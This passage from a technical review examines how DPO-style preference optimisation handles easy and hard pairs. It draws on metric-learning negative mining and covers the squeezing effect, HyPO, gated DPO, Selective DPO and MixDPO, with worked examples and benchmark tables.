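Suppose the preferred response is sensible and the rejected one is gibberish, so the reference model already puts the preferred one ahead by 40 nats of log-probability. A triplet loss would give no gradient on an example this easy. DPO initially gives the pair a weight of 0.5, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the lead has to grow from 40 to about 69 nats before the weight falls to 0.05. Nearly all of that growth doesn't help the model tell the two responses apart.

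The opposite error occurs when the reference model favours the rejected response. If it does so by 10 in log-probability, and training has narrowed the margin to 2, the model being trained still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. But the reward gap is already 0.8, so the weight has dropped to 0.31. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

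Their method, HyPO, changes one term of the loss:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

HyPO is the same as DPO when the reference model favours the preferred response. When the reference model favours the rejected response, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, so the weight depends only on the current model. The table compares the weights at $\beta = 0.1$ with those of a loss that has no reference model.

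| Pair | $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ | $\Delta_\theta$ | DPO | HyPO | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, at the start | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Reference wrong, at the start | −10 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Reference wrong, partly corrected | −10 | −2 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only the loss without a reference model treats an easy pair as metric learning would. But without the reference model, nothing in the loss limits how far the tuned model drifts, which is why Yuan, Yu and colleagues kept the reference for the other pairs. HyPO therefore fixes premature satisfaction but doesn't change how easy pairs are treated.

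Premature satisfaction could affect many pairs. On the UltraFeedback training data, a Llama-3-8B model preference-tuned with SimPO still gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Length probably explains part of this, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a preferred response of 210 tokens has a total log-probability 10 lower than a rejected response of 200 tokens, although the two are equally probable per token.

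In a like-for-like test with Llama-3-8B, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs in which the preferred response was more probable from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its answers also won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a better reference model and a constant margin. On Llama-3 models, this full version scored 8.9 points above DPO on average. Without the additions, HyPO scored 4.7 points above DPO, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the full version's lead.

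Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify mistakes in the data. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other answer, DPO's training signal towards the wrong answer weakens early, while HyPO's stays strong for longer.

### The squeezing effect

Easy pairs can do harm as well as waste computation, because a language model's probabilities must sum to one, so pushing down an improbable response changes the probabilities of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work with Sutherland, explains the squeezing effect with a model that predicts a single token from a fixed hidden state.

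The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Gradient descent on the log-probability of a rejected token $l$, with step size $s$, changes the scores as follows:

$$z_l' = z_l - s(1 - p_l), \qquad z_i' = z_i + s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token}$$

The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the model's top choice gets the biggest increase. For example, suppose a model is completing the sentence "The weather today is", and training pushes down the implausible word "purple" with a step of size 1.

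| Next word | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| warm | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| mild | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| purple | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The share of "purple" was already close to zero, and it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The share of "sunny" rose by 10.3 points, most of which came from "warm" and "mild", two good words that were not in the update. Their scores rose, but by much less than that of "sunny", so their shares shrank.

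The outcome differs if the rejected word is likely. Pushing down "sunny" by the same step lowers its probability from 70% to 59.5%, and all three other words gain. The push on a rejected token's score is $s(1 - p_l)$, which is largest when the token is already improbable. An easy triplet has no such push, and its similarities do not have to add up to a fixed total.

DPO's weight gives some protection when a rejected response is improbable because DPO has pushed it down, since the reward gap is then usually wide and the weight small. Responses that were improbable before training don't get this protection, because their pairs start at a weight of 0.5 like any other.

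### Why the pull on the preferred response doesn't cancel it

DPO pairs each push down on a rejected response with a pull up on a preferred one. If "warm" is preferred and "purple" is rejected, the pull on "warm" lowers the scores of "sunny" and "mild" by exactly as much as the push on "purple" raises them, so only the scores of "warm" and "purple" change. With the same step size, the probability of "warm" rises from 20% to 40.7%, and there is no squeezing.

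Ren accepts this but argues that the cancellation fails in longer responses. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the two updates share a context only up to the first word that differs. After that, each push acts in a context with no matching pull, and the effect can build up over the sequence.

Ren supports the argument with a small experiment, in which a model with 16 tokens learned to predict each token from the one before it, using random preferred and rejected sequences of equal length. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, but training on both made them more peaked, even though the pulls toward preferred tokens and the pushes away from rejected ones were equally strong. Each pull raises the probability of its own target, so many pulls spread probability across tokens, while pushes on different tokens all tend to raise the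 probability of the same top-ranked token.

Ren then looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, tuned on 5,000 preference pairs. The probability of most responses, including strings of random words that resembled neither response in any pair, fell much faster during DPO than during SFT at the same learning rate. That probability went to the sequence made up of the model's top choice at every position, which became more likely throughout training. Squeezing predicts this rise, and a fall in the preferred response's probability alone would not have shown squeezing.

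One remedy is to make the rejected responses more probable before DPO starts. Ren did this by including them in SFT alongside the preferred ones. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT favoured the resulting model over one trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the model trained the usual way.

### Turning down the push on improbable responses

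The most direct claim that easy negatives cause trouble comes from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text, to write captions. Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a cooling weight,

$$w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level below which a response counts as easy, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. The weight depends on how probable the response is now, so unlike DPO's own weight it can be low from the first step.

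In a comparison on 10,000 simple captioning examples, with both methods starting from the same model, DPO shifted the output probabilities by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cooled version shifted them by about 0.15. DPO often put over 80% of the probability on the top token, while the cooled version put 50–60% there. DPO's calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25, while the cooled version's stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

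The ablations don't support the abstract's claim that most of the improvement comes from the cooling weight. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions.

| Version | CIDEr on COCO captions |
|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 |
| Constant weight instead of cooling | 141.5 |
| No preference stage at all | 140.7 |
| No smoothed SFT beforehand | 137.6 |
| Very easy negatives left in | 137.4 |

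Removing the easiest negatives adds 5.2 points, whereas cooling adds 1.1. The gain from removal is better evidence against easy negatives than the cooling weight is. With those negatives left in, the preference stage made captions worse than skipping it, but on two tests of visual question answering the same model scored slightly higher than the one that skipped the stage.

Two details complicate the result. The rejected captions were copies of the preferred ones with small errors added by GPT-4o, so a rejected caption could be easy, in the sense of being improbable, and still look almost the same as the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues also say the smoothed SFT stage keeps rejected captions from becoming too improbable, but the penalty in their formula applies when those captions are too *probable*, so as written it lowers their probability to a threshold and then stops.

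Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, apply a similar idea to text. Their gate multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

$$g = \sigma\left(\alpha\,[s - \tau]\right)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With their settings of $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is 0.99 at a mean of 0.20, 0.5 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which can catch a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response.

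The next table shows how log-probabilities change for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that also pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values, and IPO has a fixed target for the gap.

| Method | Lead of preferred over rejected | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
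| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, mean probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO has nearly the widest lead of any method Mouiche and Bahi tested and does the most damage to unrelated responses, which fits the squeezing account. The second row supports Ren's remedy less well. SFT on both responses reduced the damage to unrelated responses by about a quarter but did not help the preferred one.

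The gate may work largely because it strengthens the pull on the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response's log-ratio is 0, the rejected one's is −30, and the gate is 0.1. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has a reward gap of 3 and a weight of 0.047 on both responses. With the gate, the gap inside the loss is only 0.3, so the weight rises to 0.43. The push on the rejected response is 0.1 times that, or 0.043, which is almost unchanged, while the pull on the preferred response is about nine times as strong. Mouiche and Bahi call this second effect delayed saturation. It makes the gate similar to methods such as MIO, which support the preferred response directly. Cal-DPO's result shows that a method can reverse the preferred response's fall without a gate.

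How much there is to repair depends heavily on the model. The gate raised the preferred response's probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But for LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, DPO had lowered the preferred response's log-probability by only 0.06 and the rejected response's by 0.88, so training had barely changed the model. Mouiche and Bahi also trained for five or six epochs, longer than many developers do, which gives squeezing more time to build up.

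Better probabilities may not mean better answers. The gated models' win rates against their ungated counterparts ranged from 52.0% to 68.7%, measured on only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, chance alone can easily shift a win rate by nine points, although the gated model won more often in all 32 comparisons.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the loss. According to its analysis, pushing down rejected responses makes errors in the predicted probabilities grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation counters this by computing the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours flatter regions. The paper's version, logits-SAM, shifts only the output layer and so adds almost no overhead. It improved DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B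 and Gemma-2B-IT, and also worked with variants of DPO. The paper treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing, although squeezing is only one proposed cause of displacement.

### Evidence that rejected responses help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found evidence that lowering the probability of rejected responses isn't mostly harmful. They split DPO's gradient into a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers that of rejected ones, and removed one part at a time. The win rate fell when they removed the second part early in training, and also when they removed the first part late in training.

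They chose those phases with a method they call endpoint probing. They let the fully trained model answer new prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the update made those answers more probable. The test uses an inner product of gradients, as the gradient entanglement calculation does.

On prompts like those in the training data, the pull on preferred responses accounted for nearly all of the change in the model. On prompts from a different dataset, the pull at first moved the model towards its final answers and the push moved it away, but these effects later reversed. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the late push may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT to unfamiliar tasks.

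The probing result alone doesn't show that the push is useful. The trained model generates the final answers by taking its top choice at each step, and squeezing also moves probability towards top choices. A harmful push could therefore score well late in training. The win rates are stronger evidence because they measure the quality of the answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also built a version of DPO that gradually shifts its emphasis from preferred to rejected responses. Averaged over three runs, it beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval with Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B. This fits poorly with the squeezing account, which predicts that pushing down rejected responses does the most harm late in training, when they are least probable. The new version has two extra settings, chosen on validation data, so part of its lead may come from tuning. Training also lasted only two epochs, and DPO's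 own weighting still reduced the size of updates on pairs that were already separated.

These experiments do not separate improbable rejected responses from the rest. A developer could accept both findings by keeping all the rejected responses and training less strongly against only those the model would hardly ever write. The model has little left to learn from such responses, as the inheritance view holds, but contrary to that view, training against them can sometimes be harmful.

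### Whether easy pairs teach length

Easy pairs could also do harm by teaching a surface feature, such as length, that happens to separate the two responses. DPO's weight does not prevent this. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1, so the totals rise by 30 and 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the reward gap is then 2 and the weight drops to 0.12, although the model has learned nothing about why one response is better.

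Ren mentions that models learn to write longer answers when annotators consistently favour them. This label bias would affect difficult pairs as well as easy ones.

HyPO's results weakly suggest that training on hard pairs can also make answers longer. HyPO gives more weight to hard pairs, those that the reference model gets wrong. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate over DPO's by 16.5 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 3.8, so most of the gain probably came from longer answers. But the other three models showed no such difference, and the tests used the version of HyPO with the extra margin and the better reference model. Testing whether easy pairs lengthen answers more would require training on easy and hard pairs with the same differences in length, then comparing the lengths of the models' answers.

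## Whether to train on pairs that are hard to tell apart

Metric learning mostly trains on hard pairs, since easy ones may teach a model little. But it avoids the very hardest negatives, which can make the model collapse and are often mislabeled. Researchers who tune language models disagree about whether to train on hard pairs, partly because they mean different things by "hard".

### How metric learning chooses negatives

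Semi-hard mining takes the closest negative in the batch that is still further from the anchor than the positive is:

$$n^\star = \underset{n:\; d_{an} > d_{ap}}{\arg\min}\; d_{an}$$

If the positive is at distance 0.8 and the negatives are at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, the rule picks the negative at 0.9. The rule uses the model's current distances, so the triplets get harder as the model improves. Schroff and colleagues took this idea from curriculum learning, which orders training examples from easy to hard.

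Such negatives can run out. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) argues that once training has separated most classes, few negatives remain in the narrow band just beyond the positive, and the model stops improving. Schroff and colleagues did see progress slow sharply after 500 hours of training, though more training still helped.

Choosing negatives at random doesn't solve this, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If vectors of length one are spread evenly in $n$ dimensions, the distance $d$ between two of them has the density

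$$q(d) \propto d^{\,n-2}\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{4}d^2\right]^{\frac{n-3}{2}}$$

With 128 dimensions, nearly all distances lie within about 0.12 of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). At a margin of 0.2, a negative at distance $\sqrt{2}$ produces a loss only if the positive's squared distance exceeds 1.8.

The closest negatives have a different problem, which is that noise makes the direction of their gradient unreliable. The gradient moves the negative directly away from the anchor, but training makes both positions slightly uncertain. An error of 0.1 turns that direction by at most about six degrees when the two points are 1.0 apart, but by up to about 90 degrees when they are 0.1 apart.

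Wu and colleagues therefore sample each negative with a probability proportional to $\min(\lambda, 1/q(d_{an}))$, where $q$ is the density of distances. Dividing by this density gives every distance a similar chance of selection. In 128 dimensions, a negative at distance 1.2 gets about 190 times the weight of one at 1.41. The cap $\lambda$ stops the closest negatives, which are extremely rare, from getting enormous weights.

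The table compares the sampling methods by recall at 1 on Stanford Online Products. The margin-based loss in the last row compares each distance with a boundary that the model learns.

| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet, squared distances | – | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distances | – | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin-based | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

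With semi-hard sampling, the contrastive loss gains 19 points and matches the triplet loss. Much of the triplet loss's reputation may therefore come from the sampling that people use with it. The advantage of distance weighting over semi-hard sampling is less clear. It improves results by only 0.7 points for the best loss and worsens them by ten for the contrastive loss, although Wu and colleagues say they never found good settings for distance weighting with the contrastive loss.

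### False negatives

A false negative is a positive that the training data treats as a negative, such as a wren mislabelled as a sparrow. Mining for hard negatives tends to find these mistakes, because a good model places the mislabelled wren close to the other wrens. Schroff and colleagues avoided searching their full dataset for the hardest faces partly because mislabelled and badly photographed ones would dominate.

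False negatives are unavoidable when there are no labels at all. The usual method then makes a positive by altering a copy of the anchor photo and draws the negatives at random. With ten equally common classes and 510 negatives, about 51 of them belong to the anchor's own class. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for this without finding out which ones they are. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a random photo shares the anchor's class. The average of $e^S$ over random photos mixes true negatives and positives in the proportions $1-\rho$ and $\rho$, so the average over true negatives is

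$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\text{average of } e^{S} \text{ over random photos} \;-\; \rho \times \text{average of } e^{S} \text{ over positives}\right)$$

If the two averages are 2.0 and 6.0 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the corrected value is 1.56. Using 1.56 in the loss instead of 2.0 weakens the push on the negatives. *I-Con* (2025) describes the effect as removing false repulsion and strengthening attraction.

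The correction raised accuracy by 4.26 points on STL10, a photo dataset with ten classes. It added one point on a dataset with 100 classes, where only about one in a hundred random negatives is false.

In text retrieval, the anchor is a search query and the negatives are passages that supposedly don't answer it. Annotators miss many relevant passages, and *ARHN* (2026) notes that such passages produce conflicting gradients when they are sampled repeatedly during training. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models check the hard negatives and relabel the relevant ones as positives. This improved two retrieval models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a collection of search tasks.

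The statistical correction needs an average over many negatives, so DPO can't use it, because DPO has only one rejected response per pair. A developer has to either judge each pair separately or assume that a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

### Four meanings of a hard pair

In preference data, "hard" can mean that the two responses have similar ratings, that the model gives them similar hidden states, that the pair has a high loss, or that its label is wrong or arbitrary. A pair can be hard in one of these senses but not in another.

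Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. Both responses work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The preferred response then gives the total as 408, and the rejected one gives 418. Annotators rate the preferred response 9 and the rejected one 2.

| Meaning of "hard" | The multiplication pair | Closest case in metric learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small rating gap | Easy, with a gap of 7 | A negative that may belong to the anchor's class |
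| Similar hidden states | Hard, since only one number differs | A negative that closely resembles the positive |
| High loss | Hard for a model that adds badly, easy for one that adds well | A negative closer to the anchor than the positive |
| Wrong or arbitrary label | Easy, since 408 is correct | A false negative |

Only the high-loss row matches what metric learning calls a hard negative. A DPO loss above 0.69 means the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, as the distances do in a hard triplet. A loss slightly below 0.69 makes the pair semi-hard. Hidden-state similarity compares the two responses with each other, whereas a hard negative is close to the anchor. A rating gap doesn't depend on the model.

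In real data, too, a pair can be hard to tell apart in one sense but not in another. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that the gaps in GPT-4 ratings for high-loss pairs overlapped heavily with those for low-loss pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, found that pairs with larger rating gaps tended to have responses *closer* together in an embedding model's space. They attribute this to the embedding model, but the multiplication pair shows that responses can be very similar and still differ greatly in quality.

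### The case for dropping hard pairs

Gao and colleagues define a pair's difficulty as its average loss when held out of training. They split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and use each model to compute the loss of every pair in the other half. They do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. A pair with a high average loss is one that models get wrong after training on other pairs.

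Models learned to separate 300 test pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which covered four models and ten samples of the data for each. The average step at which a model learned a pair had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the pair's average held-out loss.

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were trained on the pairs in random order, on the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or on only the easiest 50 to 60%. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. The learning rate was tuned for the random order, which if anything favoured ordinary DPO.

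Selective DPO trains on the easiest half of the pairs, in order of difficulty. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-adjusted rate first and the raw one second.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 18.2 / 15.5 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 / 13.1 | 19.1 / 15.9 |
| DPO, assuming 60% of labels are correct | 15.2 / 12.7 | 17.7 / 14.8 |
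| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 22.0 / 20.3 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 / 28.9 | 24.9 / 25.3 |

This table is weaker evidence than the experiment before it, because Gao and colleagues copied the plain DPO scores from another paper and tuned the learning rate of their own method. They also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers.

### Too difficult or wrongly labelled?

Gao and colleagues think hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. Their best evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model on 71%, and the 14-billion-parameter model on 81%. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best cut-off should depend much less on model size.

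They also tried to rule out wrong labels by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. But this test can only detect a problem if most of those labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would correct that 30% and corrupt the other 70%. Letting a reward model decide which labels to flip is a better test, and it also gained less than one point.

The printed examples suggest that both explanations are right, for different pairs. Near the point where performance starts to drop, the labels are correct but the tasks are difficult, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the very top of the ranking, some labels look wrong. For example, one prompt asks the model to choose between "yes", "no" and "impossible to say", and the rejected response is "Yes", while the preferred one is a gushing paragraph about the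 World Cup that never picks an option.

The easiest pairs explain why the World Cup pair has such a high loss. In all three printed examples of easy pairs, the rejected response is in the same childish style, full of giggles and bouncing. A model that has learned from hundreds of such pairs to avoid this style will get the World Cup pair wrong, because there the chosen response uses it. High held-out loss therefore identifies pairs that contradict the rest of the dataset, and a wrong label is one possible cause.

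Dropping the difficult but correct pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, where Selective DPO did worse than DPO with all four models. The drop was less than one point with Gemma-2 9B, but Mistral-7B fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to missing mathematics and partly to answers in the wrong format.

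In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested near-ties separately from wrong labels. They scored every pair with a reward model and formed three subsets of 2,000 pairs, in which the response labelled as preferred scored much higher than the other, about the same, or much lower. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for Llama-3.2-3B after DPO on each subset.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
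|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Reward model agrees | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Reward model indifferent | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Reward model disagrees | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Selected by BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on near-ties did 5 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with apparently wrong labels did up to 57 points worse. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from false negatives rather than ambiguity, which supports the tuning view's emphasis on correct labels.

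The pairs with apparently wrong labels were as easy to learn as the pairs with the clearest labels, in that the training loss fell as fast on both. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because a reversed label conflicts with the labels of similar pairs when most of the dataset is correct, but not when all the labels in the subset are reversed.

BeeS, the selection method of Deng and colleagues, combines the reward model's score gap with the implicit reward gap of a small model that they tuned on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is correct, and combines them as

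$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1 - p_i)}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the combined value is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, and the pair ranks lower. Combining them matters because the two gaps are only weakly correlated. On TL;DR, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps gave a win rate of 30.75%, well below that of training on random pairs.

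On UltraFeedback and a variant of it, Llama-3 8B models trained on the 6,000 pairs that BeeS ranked highest beat models trained on all the pairs. Their win rates were about 4 points higher before adjusting for length and 1.4 to 4.1 points higher after.

Deng and colleagues also tested selecting pairs whose two responses depend on the prompt to nearly the same degree, a loose measure of similarity. For the Llama-3 8B base model, this was hardly better than choosing pairs at random. For the instruction-tuned version, it beat random choice by 3.4 to 5.5 points, and with responses the model had written itself, it also beat training on the full dataset, 34.95% to 32.31%. Similar pairs may therefore be useful to a model that can already tell them apart, which fits the capacity account.

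### Training hard pairs with SFT instead

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs damage DPO but think they are still worth using. They measured difficulty by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two responses. They split UltraFeedback into three levels by this gap, trained Llama-3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that win rates fell as the gaps got smaller.

Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from easy to hard. It then switches to SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. The next table gives their main results, with the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 listed before the raw one. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

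| Method | Llama-3: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 3.73 / 10.19 | 3.9 | 4.82 | 2.39 / 1.24 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
| DPO | 9.37 / 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 | 5.14 / 4.72 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| IPO | 5.89 / 11.55 | 20.6 | 6.01 | 5.45 / 4.60 | 6.8 | 4.73 |
| KTO | 4.27 / 3.98 | 17.6 | 6.03 | 5.02 / 3.23 | 5.0 | 4.56 |
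| R-DPO | 6.92 / 11.06 | 18.9 | 5.97 | 6.03 / 4.60 | 9.7 | 5.29 |
| SimPO | 6.77 / 14.04 | 20.2 | 6.09 | 4.30 / 5.47 | 11.2 | 5.34 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 / 30.43 | 20.5 | 5.82 | 3.91 / 5.47 | 10.2 | 4.98 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 / 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 | 7.67 / 6.71 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

Three more baselines, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models. MixDPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard, it was nearly four points behind DPO with Llama-3 and about level with Mistral. The abstract's claim that MixDPO consistently improves on DPO across three benchmarks is therefore too strong.

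Selective DPO looks much less impressive in Pang and colleagues' results than in Gao and colleagues'. With Llama-3, its raw win rate is still almost twice DPO's, but its length-adjusted rate is slightly lower than DPO's. Pang and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, but most of Selective DPO's apparent advantage in Pang and colleagues' results comes from longer answers.

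MixDPO also beat DPO with Qwen2.5-7B (3.45% versus 2.38%, adjusted for length), with the instruction-tuned Llama-3 (29.47% versus 19.53%), and on the smaller Argilla dataset (9.23% versus 2.90%). It also preserved Mistral's arithmetic, with a GSM8K score of 38.5% both before preference tuning and after MixDPO. The score fell to 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO.

### What the ablations reveal about MixDPO

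To isolate the effect of the SFT stage, Pang and colleagues compared three runs with the same DPO stage. One stopped there, one continued with DPO on the hard pairs, and one switched to SFT. The SFT run had the best length-adjusted win rate. Their other ablations with Llama-3 show that the result depends heavily on which pairs are used for SFT.

| Version | Length-adjusted | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| MixDPO, SFT for gaps below 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 |
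| SFT for gaps below 1.0 | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| SFT for gaps below 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| Hardest tenth swapped with the next tenth | 8.72 | 30.31 |
| Difficulty measured by a reward model | 7.05 | 27.95 |
| Difficulty measured by embedding distance | 8.75 | 19.13 |
| SFT on all preferred responses, no DPO | 0.27 | 1.74 |

With a threshold of 1.0, MixDPO falls below DPO's length-adjusted 9.37%. In the swap, the hardest tenth of the pairs goes to DPO and the next tenth to SFT. Pang and colleagues present the swap's result as a sign of robustness because it is close to the baselines, but the swap removes MixDPO's length-adjusted lead over DPO. The two rows with other measures of difficulty are hard to interpret because those runs used a learning rate a tenth of the main run's.

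The threshold of 0.5 probably matters because it separates ties from other pairs. Pang and colleagues describe it as the smallest nonzero difference between ratings, so a pair with a smaller gap has two equal ratings. All five of the hardest pairs they print are ties. In one, both responses are rated 8 and replace a word with "INFUSE", but the preferred one continues "a few more ideas into" where the rejected one has "to".

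The label on a tied pair is arbitrary, so on average it gives DPO no signal, and each update adds noise or teaches an accidental preference. SFT doesn't use the comparison, so an arbitrary label does no harm as long as the response is good. Once the threshold rises to 1.0, pairs with a real preference are also used for SFT, which discards the information in their labels.

Pang and colleagues tested this directly by running DPO on 2,000 tied pairs. Llama-3 became slightly worse than it was before preference tuning, whether the responses in each pair were both good or both bad, while Mistral became slightly better. Ties alone therefore do little damage, at least in small numbers.

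### Whether the order matters

Selective DPO and MixDPO both sort pairs from easy to hard, but sorting seems to matter less than selecting which pairs to train on. When Gao and colleagues trained on the easy pairs, they got similar results whether they sorted or shuffled them. Pang and colleagues found that sorting helped, but their sorted run included the hard pairs, so sorting also changed which pairs the model saw last.

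Earlier results also conflict, according to the review by Gao and colleagues. Kim and Lee (2024) sorted examples by prompt length and attention scores and found no clear benefit, while Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) reported gains but also used several pairs per prompt and kept updating the reference model. These curricula fix the order before training, whereas semi-hard mining measures difficulty again for every batch. Gao and colleagues found that even a ranking from a smaller model in the same family worked less well than the model's own ranking.

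### Deliberately hard negatives

Some developers create hard pairs by making a small change that turns a correct response into a wrong one. *MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts how two drugs interact. The model writes out its reasoning and then fills in a block with the type and direction of the interaction. To make each rejected response, a program copied the correct one and changed only that block, for example by reversing which drug affects the other. This prevents the model from telling the responses apart by length or style.

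The finished system beat GPT-4o by 6.7 percentage points on pairs of drugs that were not in its training data. It also uses retrieval and reasoning distilled from larger models, so this figure doesn't show how much the hard negatives contributed. Riyazat and colleagues keep pairs with a small difference in quality because, they argue, the model is uncertain about them and benefits most from their gradient. But their loss multiplies each pair's contribution by the difference in score between the two responses, so pairs with small differences count for little.

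Such pairs may be safe to train on because of where the responses differ, although the mechanism view implies that nearly identical responses are dangerous. In the sentiment example of Yuan and colleagues, the damage occurred in the shared words after the differing label. If the changed block comes at the end, the two responses have exactly the same gradient for the shared reasoning before it, so the gradients cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. The multiplication pair would be safe for the same reason. This suggests that similarity between hidden states is too crude a measure for deciding which pairs to drop.

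### Opposite repairs for hard triplets and hard pairs

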